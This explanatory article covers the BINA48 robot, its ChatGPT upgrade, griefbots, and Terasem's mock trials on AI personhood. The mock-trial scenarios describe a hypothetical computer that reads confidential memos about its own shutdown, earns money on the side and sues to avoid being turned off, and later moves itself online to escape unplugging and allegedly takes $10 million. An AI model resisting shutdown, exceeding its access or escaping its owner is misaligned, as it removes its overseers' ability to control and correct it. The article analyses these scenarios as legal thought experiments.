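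The same caution applies to BINA48's apparent self-awareness. Duncan recalled leaving the robot alone and hearing it complain about being ignored, and he told Seven Days that it had "shadow glimpses" of self-awareness. But he also said that people had written its lines. The Middlebury Campus called BINA48 the world's only sentient robot, although Duncan said in 2019 that no robot was sentient yet.

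### Interviews, classrooms and a documentary

BINA48 became widely known in 2010, when Amy Harmon interviewed it for the New York Times. Its best-known conversation was with Ronson, who visited it for GQ. For hours the robot gave him random or evasive replies. Then he asked about its childhood, and it told him in detail about a brother who had come back from Vietnam, done well for ten years, and then become homeless and estranged from the family. Ronson briefly felt he was talking to a real person, but soon afterwards the robot began repeating "Doesn't everyone have a solar?"

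Martine Rothblatt later told him that the story about the brother was true. So the system had stored one of Bina's memories and retrieved it in response to a relevant question, as a good archive should. It had also revealed to a journalist the drinking and money troubles of a man who was not there to object. Any accurate mindfile will contain other people's secrets, and on LifeNaut the person who uploads the mindfile controls its privacy settings.

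Rothblatt struck Ronson as a little disappointed with the robot. She compared it to a car from the 1890s and suggested that its message might be "Do better than this". Hanson was more confident, telling Radiolab that he had a 90 to 98 per cent chance of living to see a true robotic double of a human being.

Duncan took the robot to TEDx events in Harlem, Madrid, Havana and Orlando. In 2017 it joined a course on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California, and became the first robot that an accredited American university recognised as a student. The following year William Barry, the philosopher behind that project, used it to help teach a class at the US Army's academy at West Point. Sillen began his documentary by filming the California course. In Filmmaker Magazine's *This Isn’t Just Any AI*, he said the robot was due an upgrade halfway through but did not get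 it until a year later. It therefore finished the course on its old software, so its enrolment is not strong evidence that it understood philosophy.

At the premiere of Sillen's film, Duncan said he had met almost no negativity from audiences, according to Claghorn's *Minds Meet Machines Projecting Eternal Love at “Love Machina” Premiere*, written for the Sundance festival. Rothblatt added that the "uncanny valley", the idea that people recoil from things that look nearly human, had turned out to be "bullshit". However, Paste's *Ignore the Chatbot Behind Love Machina‘s Curtain* called the robot a "haunted mannequin".

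### Stephanie Dinkins and the question of race

Bina Rothblatt is Black, and most of the people who gave her robot its face and voice were white men. The artist Stephanie Dinkins, who is also Black, began a series called "Conversations with Bina48" in 2014 to explore what a world run by algorithms might mean for minorities. She has talked with the robot about race, racism and civil rights. Paste reports that in Sillen's film Dinkins is uneasy about the robot's answers on these subjects and about its relationship to real Black people. Sillen said Dinkins's wider argument asks how anyone can get this technology right when society hasn't got basic civil rights right.

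Others noticed the same problem. Hanson's engineers admit in the film that nearly all their earlier robots looked like white men, and that they struggled with the skin. The Pop Break's *Sundance Film Festival Review* says the designer, who is white, worried about getting the portrayal wrong. POV Magazine's *A Tale of Two A.I. Documentaries at Sundance* mentions a discussion of the robot's "white speech patterns".

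This is a problem for Terasem's theory as well as its public image. Rothblatt expects mindware to fill gaps in a mindfile by borrowing from the person's social and cultural background. In BINA48, programmers filled many of the gaps from their own backgrounds instead. If Bina never talked about some aspect of racism in her interviews, the robot's answer might come from someone who had never experienced it, and listeners couldn't tell from the robot's voice.

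Terasem has engaged with the criticism to some extent. Duncan acknowledges that the developers affected the robot's personality, and he uses it to start conversations about who is missing from the technology industry. In 2018 he and the robot shared a stage with Dinkins at Eyebeam, an arts organisation in New York, for an event on representation. Labelling every stored line with its author would answer the criticism more directly, because people could then tell which words were Bina's.

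### Adding a language model

Around 2018, Terasem added a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to the robot's software, and Duncan began to hear the robot say things that were new to him. Developers made a larger change in the summer of 2023, when they connected the software to ChatGPT. Sillen filmed that work for *Love Machina*, which opened at Sundance in January 2024 and includes a comparison of the robot's conversation before and after.

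The interviewer for Filmmaker Magazine found the comparison "astonishing". The Toronto critic Kelly, in *Love Machina Hot Docs 2024 Review*, called the difference "astronomical". Sillen had struggled to picture mindware when Rothblatt described it in 2017, but when ChatGPT appeared, he thought, "That's exactly what she's talking about."

The scene is good evidence that the robot became more fluent, but much weaker evidence that it became more like Bina, because ChatGPT is fluent whoever it is imitating. Testing the likeness would require putting the same questions to ChatGPT with Bina's mindfile, ChatGPT with a stranger's mindfile, and Bina herself. If people who knew her could not tell which version of ChatGPT had her mindfile, the improvement would have come from the language model. The scene was also selected and edited, and Sillen said it is easy to make a robot seem cleverer or stupider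 in the editing room, though he tried not to.

The upgrade may even have made the robot less reliable as a record. The old program often talked nonsense, but its story about the brother was based on an interview. A language model can invent an equally moving story about a brother who never existed. A family that wants to hear a grandmother's memories could be worse off with invented ones than with no answer.

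Novoa made his remark about mindware two years after the upgrade, so at least one senior figure in Terasem does not think ChatGPT counts. He suggests combining language models with cognitive architectures, which are programs designed to reproduce the steps of human thought. That would address one weakness of BINA48, since a model of how Bina reasons, which nobody has yet built, might predict what she would say about something new.

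### Griefbots and digital twins

Other people use similar AI technology to talk to the dead. *Eternal You*, a documentary by Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck that also played at Sundance in 2024, follows some of them. One man exchanges text messages with a simulation of his late girlfriend. A mother in South Korea puts on a virtual reality headset to hug her dead daughter. POV Magazine found the simulated girlfriend's messages specific enough to feel familiar and vague enough to avoid mistakes, much like BINA48's.

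Programs of this kind, often called griefbots, only have to comfort the people using them, although a therapist in the film warns that they may stop people from letting go. A mindclone has to be conscious and to be the person who died, so comforting relatives isn't enough.

A "digital twin" of a person has another purpose, to predict how that person will answer or behave. Bainbridge's experiment with ChatGPT comes close to this. A twin has the advantage that its maker can check it against a living person, and it could be useful even if it were right only most of the time.

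Terasem was collecting mindfiles in 2006, long before ChatGPT made it easy to imitate people, but that doesn't show that it influenced later companies. POV Magazine compares BINA48 with the products in *Eternal You* but doesn't report any link between them. A company that wanted to simulate the dead could have got the idea from science fiction, as the Rothblatts partly did.

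## Could a conscious computer have legal rights?

Terasem holds that a mindclone should be a legal person. Martine Rothblatt first made a similar argument in 2003, at a mock trial where she represented an imaginary computer called BINA48. She commissioned the robot of the same name four years later.

The lawyers in Terasem's mock trials argued mostly about *standing*, the legal right to bring a case, which a court checks before it considers the merits. In American federal courts, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, to an interest that the law protects, that the defendant is causing the injury, and that a court order would probably remedy it. A computer whose owner is about to unplug it can easily meet the last two requirements, but the first is difficult because the law normally treats a machine's survival as its owner's concern. A judge can therefore dismiss the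 case without hearing evidence about whether the computer is conscious.

### San Francisco, 2003

The first trial took place at a conference of the International Bar Association. In the story, the Exabit Corporation had built BINA48 to replace its customer-service staff and had trained it to empathise with callers. The computer read in confidential memos that Exabit planned to shut it down and reuse its parts, so it emailed several lawyers and offered to pay them from the $10,000 it had earned by moonlighting as an online researcher. In DQWeek's *Preparing for an Intelligent Future*, Rothblatt explains that computers were expected to reach human-level intelligence within 10 to 20 years, and that real lawyers would then probably get such messages.

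Rothblatt asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep BINA48 running until a full trial. Rothblatt's *Plaintiff’s Brief* (2006) lists the claims as battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress and animal cruelty. The animal cruelty claim was the most modest, since legislatures protect animals without making them persons. But prosecutors, not animals, usually enforce cruelty laws, so this claim did not solve the problem of standing.

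Marc Bernstein, who represented Exabit, accepted that a conscious computer might deserve some protection. According to *Man and the Machines* (Soskis, 2004), Bernstein objected that Rothblatt had assumed what she needed to prove, because BINA48 might only be simulating consciousness. He asked whether people would one day have to act as legal guardians to intelligent toasters.

The audience served as the jury and sided overwhelmingly with the computer. The verdict is weak evidence of how people would treat a real machine, because an actress playing BINA48's hologram sat beside Rothblatt and showed hope and terror as the lawyers spoke.

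Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer playing the judge, overruled the jury. He thought that no legislature had given computers standing and doubted that a court could do so alone. He stayed his order so that BINA48 could appeal, and the Law Gazette reported that he would stop Exabit from turning it off in the meantime. A real court would have had to issue a temporary injunction to do that, because staying an order that refuses an injunction still leaves the owner free to act.

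*AI Sues for Its Life in Mock Trial* (tuba_dude, 2003), a post about the trial on the technology site Slashdot, drew 823 comments. One reader argued that if Exabit saved a copy of BINA48 before switching it off, the shutdown would be more like dreamless sleep than death. This is a good objection to treating every shutdown as a killing, though it helps BINA48 only if someone eventually runs the copy.

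### Florida, 2005

Terasem then invented a backstory for a second trial. In it, BINA48 lost its appeals in California, moved its program to an identical Exabit computer in Florida, and earned more money to pay lawyers. The hearing took place on 10 December 2005 at Terasem's first Colloquium on the Law of Transhuman Persons. Rothblatt argued against Susan Fonseca-Klein before David Silverman, a serving county judge, and Anthony Dutton, a business lawyer.

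This time Rothblatt relied on the US Constitution. She argued that Exabit was enslaving BINA48, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids, and denying it the due process that the Fourteenth guarantees. She also asked the court not to allow racial discrimination against BINA48 based on its substrate.

Fonseca-Klein replied that both amendments protect persons and citizens, and that a computer is neither. She added that no statute gave BINA48 the *capacity* to sue, the legal ability to be a party to a case. BINA48's side claimed that Terasem and three of its members had turned the computer into a Florida corporation. Fonseca-Klein answered that this came too late, because standing depends on the facts when a case begins, and BINA48 had first sued in 2003. This reply was weak because the Florida case was new. Her better argument was that if a corporation was suing, the papers should have named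 it as the plaintiff.

Her reading of the amendments is also open to challenge. Courts already treat corporations as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, so the word covers more than human beings. The Thirteenth bans slavery without saying who can be a slave. But in 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a case that campaigners had brought on behalf of five SeaWorld orcas, ruling that the Thirteenth Amendment protects only persons.

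Silverman denied BINA48 standing. He said in the ruling, which Fonseca-Klein quotes at length in *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48*, that the computer's supporters could not expect to win without "a change in the consciousness of flesh and blood voting people". He thought a national debate might be starting. Dutton disagreed with him, and the two agreed to refer the question to an appeal court.

### Is doubt enough?

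Dutton would have granted the injunction because nobody knew for sure whether BINA48 was conscious. Exabit could still have asked for a temporary shutdown if the computer broke the law or deliberately harmed the business.

This is a reasonable approach to a preliminary injunction, because a judge has to consider the harm a wrong decision would cause. An unnecessary delay would make Exabit pay for some electricity while BINA48 continued to answer the phones, but if Exabit destroyed BINA48 and it was conscious, a later ruling couldn't undo the loss.

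But Dutton did not say how much doubt was enough. Suppose a judge values a life at $10 million, thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that BINA48 is conscious, and learns that running it costs $10,000 a month. The expected loss from destroying it is $100,000, which would justify a delay of ten months. For a toaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious, the expected loss is one cent. So Dutton's rule need not protect Bernstein's toasters if judges can estimate the probability of consciousness, but nobody knows how to do that.

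The rule would also be easy to abuse. In an afternoon, a programmer could write a program that begs for its life and then make a million copies. If begging creates enough doubt, anyone could use such programs to tie up a rival's computers. The temporary order might never end, because the full trial would have to settle whether the computer was conscious.

A court could avoid most of these costs by letting Exabit switch BINA48 off as long as the company kept a complete copy. Storage is cheap, and someone could restart the program if scientists later found good evidence that it was conscious.

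### The computer as defendant

In the third trial, on 10 December 2006, BINA48 was the defendant. In this story, Charlie Fairfax, a veteran who has lost an arm, buys BINA48, uses it with a brain implant to play the online game EverQuest, and sells his points for $10 million. When he threatens to unplug the computer, it moves itself online and, he alleges, takes the money. He sues it in Alabama for breach of contract, although they have no written agreement. The plot does not fit the earlier one well, since Fairfax buys BINA48 in 2004 but Exabit still claims to own it in the 2005 trial.

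Will Rosellini represented Fairfax. One issue in his brief, Rosellini (2007), was whether BINA48 had enough connection with Alabama for a court there to hear the case. Fonseca-Klein, who had changed sides, defended the computer. She argued that because courts had refused to let BINA48 sue anyone, it would be unfair to let anyone sue BINA48. This argument was strong, because a machine with duties but no rights would be in much the same position as a slave.

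Gene Natale, a law teacher and former prosecutor, played the judge. He wrote in his decision (Natale, 2007) that he could not tell whether BINA48 was conscious or competent to help with its own defence. He would appoint three experts in artificial intelligence to examine it and then hold a hearing. If BINA48 was not conscious, or not competent, he would dismiss the case. If it was both, it would have to defend itself, could make counterclaims, and would count as a "quasi-person" for that case. Natale never declared BINA48 a quasi-person, and the trial ended before any experts could report.

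He reasoned partly from Alabama's tax code, which defines a person to include an "entity of any kind". He thought that if the state could sue BINA48 for taxes, others could sue it too. But he also quoted a dictionary that defines an entity as a thing that exists, which would include a toaster.

The competence test is also odd, because a person who is too ill to follow a case can still be sued, and the court can appoint a guardian to act for them. Under Natale's order, a conscious but confused computer would escape the lawsuit and might keep the $10 million.

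Fonseca-Klein's later piece, "United States v. AI", was probably an essay, though its title sounds like a fourth trial. Terasem's archive lists it as a single article, whereas the 2006 trial produced a brief from each side and a judge's decision. It appeared in the same issue as Koepsell's *An Outline for the Legal Ontology of Personhood*.

### One person or several?

Rothblatt would rely on psychologists to judge whether real mindclones are conscious, as in her mind uploading experiment. Human beings do not have to pass such a test to count as persons. The stakes would be much higher than in the experiment because a mindclone that failed could remain someone's property, and its owner might have a financial reason to hire sceptical experts.

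Rothblatt (2012), in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, suggested two ways to recognise someone who returns after death. A court could issue a new birth certificate, or it could cancel the death certificate on the grounds that the person's mind had only been paused. She did not choose between them. If a court cancelled a retired schoolteacher's death certificate, her mindclone might reclaim the house that her grandson had inherited. If the court issued a new birth certificate instead, the mindclone would legally be a newborn, with no claim to the house and no responsibility for the schoolteacher's debts.

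Rothblatt would let several versions of the schoolteacher share one legal identity. A version that wanted to separate could go to court with evidence from psychologists that it had become a different person and might receive a "beingness certificate". She compared this to a no-fault divorce and expected most versions to stay together.

A shared identity could be unfair, because the police might arrest one version for a fraud that another committed without its knowledge. But it would prevent people from gaining votes by copying themselves, because a thousand versions would share one vote. The problem returns once versions can separate, since a campaigner could make a thousand copies of himself, let them live apart until they differed, and apply for a thousand certificates. The law could make each new person wait eighteen years to vote, as children do, but a mindclone that remembered voting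 in a dozen elections might reasonably object.

According to Terasem's summary of its December 2025 colloquium, the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed giving AI systems verified identities tied to physical hardware, so that others can hold them accountable. This might help because it would make copies easier to count, but it would fit badly with Rothblatt's view that one person can occupy several machines.

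### Corporations and freedom of form

The law could also treat a mindclone like a corporation, which can already own property, sue and be sued. Rothblatt (2009) discussed this in an article based on a 2007 lecture. She noted that few people object to corporations having these commercial powers, but many are angry when corporations claim human rights such as free speech. She also pointed out that incorporation limits the creators' liability. If Victor Frankenstein had made his monster as an employee of "FrankenCorp", the company rather than Frankenstein would generally be responsible for it.

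In that example, however, the company makes the monster, so the monster gains no rights. If the monster were itself the corporation, it could own property, but it could still belong to shareholders. Exabit could have incorporated BINA48, kept all the shares and then dissolved it.

Limited liability could also leave victims without compensation. Suppose an incorporated mindclone with $10,000 in the bank gives advice that costs someone $5 million. The victim could win in court and still recover almost nothing. Wendell Wallach, who writes about machine ethics, told Soskis that companies might try to avoid liability by encouraging people to see their robots as autonomous. Lawmakers could require insurance, or make the creators pay whatever the mindclone could not.

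Rothblatt's broadest principle is "freedom of form", from her 2011 book *From Transgender to Transhuman*. She argues that a person's body should not dictate their gender, and that having a body of flesh should not decide who counts as a person. The principle would protect someone who moved from their body into software, but it cannot show that they have moved. A transgender woman is a person whether or not others recognise her gender, whereas sceptics doubt that there is anyone in the software at all.

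### The colloquia and journals

Rothblatt called for regular meetings on these questions in the first issue of Terasem's *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2006). She modeled them on a series of colloquia on the law of outer space that began in 1958. Michael Anissimov attended Terasem's fourth colloquium, in December 2008, at the Rothblatts' expense. According to *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (Anissimov, 2008), Rothblatt explained that satellites had forced lawyers to rethink national airspace. She thought future persons might force them to rethink what makes someone a person, and that this could take 10 to 30 years.

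The space lawyers had an advantage, because the Soviet Union had already launched Sputnik. The law professor Christopher Stone told Soskis that societies have usually waited for real cases before granting rights.

Some of the most practical talks in 2008 were about cryonics, because frozen bodies already exist. Loraine Rhodes proposed separate death certificates for reversible and irreversible "cessation of life", and a way to put a frozen person's social security number on hold. She had also contacted a former member of the panel that revises the standard US certificates. Wallach suggested that robots might first gain rights through marriage, because some humans would want to marry them.

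Terasem also held workshops on "geoethical nanotechnology", roughly the worldwide ethics of building machines at the scale of molecules. The workshops had their own journal, which Rothblatt edited. One 2008 issue included an article on engineered lung tissue alongside her mind uploading experiment.

Several well-known people wrote for the cyberconsciousness journal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote about the responsibilities of people who design new minds. The lawyer David Calverley discussed AI as a legal person, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote about emotion and thought. The philosopher Max More argued that legal status should depend on having enough of the elements of personhood.

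Many of the articles began as talks at Terasem's own events. The archive page has an invitation to submit articles by email but no mention of peer review. Lawyers had begun this debate before Terasem joined it. Michael Rivard, another contributor, had argued in the UCLA Law Review in 1992 that every self-aware species should have constitutional personhood. Natale found 999 law review articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

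The journal has since moved away from law. It lists no issues between 2014 and 2020, and no title in the 2026 issue mentions personhood or legal rights. That issue is mostly about space, as was the July 2025 colloquium on whether people should still travel to other worlds or leave it to AI. At the December colloquium, on where AI was going, Giulio Prisco said that future AI systems, though not today's language models, should eventually count as persons. Gregory Stock complained that many attendees used distant possibilities such as uploading to avoid thinking about the next 20 or 30 years.

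### The law today

No American court has recognised a computer as a person. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent, because the Patent Act requires inventors to be human. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Union has not adopted the idea.

McMenamin and Silverman both thought that any change should come from voters and legislatures. Since then, legislatures in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have banned AI personhood. An Ohio legislator proposed a broader law in 2025 that would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop people from marrying them. Rothblatt had predicted in 2006 that citizenship for AI might take much longer than a new legal definition of death.

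State bans would not defeat every argument from the mock trials, because a state law cannot override the US Constitution. A computer's lawyer in Idaho could still make Rothblatt's argument about slavery. In Brookings' *Endowed by Their Creator*, the law professor James Boyle imagined an AI called Hal that uses the same two amendments to demand its freedom. Hal also announces that it was only imitating a human being and that it finds people boring. A conscious machine might be so unlike us that psychologists would fail to recognise its consciousness.

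The law is also unsettled for people who don't want to be digitally recreated after death. *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) argues that the law has yet to recognise a "digital right to be dead". On LifeNaut, for example, the schoolteacher's grandson could make a mindfile of her without her permission.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, examines why Idaho and Utah passed their bans. It finds that legislators defined a person in terms of genetics, although both states also recognise corporations as persons, and corporations have no genes. Under the second Terasem Hypothesis, a genetic definition would exclude the schoolteacher's mindclone while it was software. The same mind might qualify if someone downloaded it into a body grown from her frozen cells, because that body would have human DNA.
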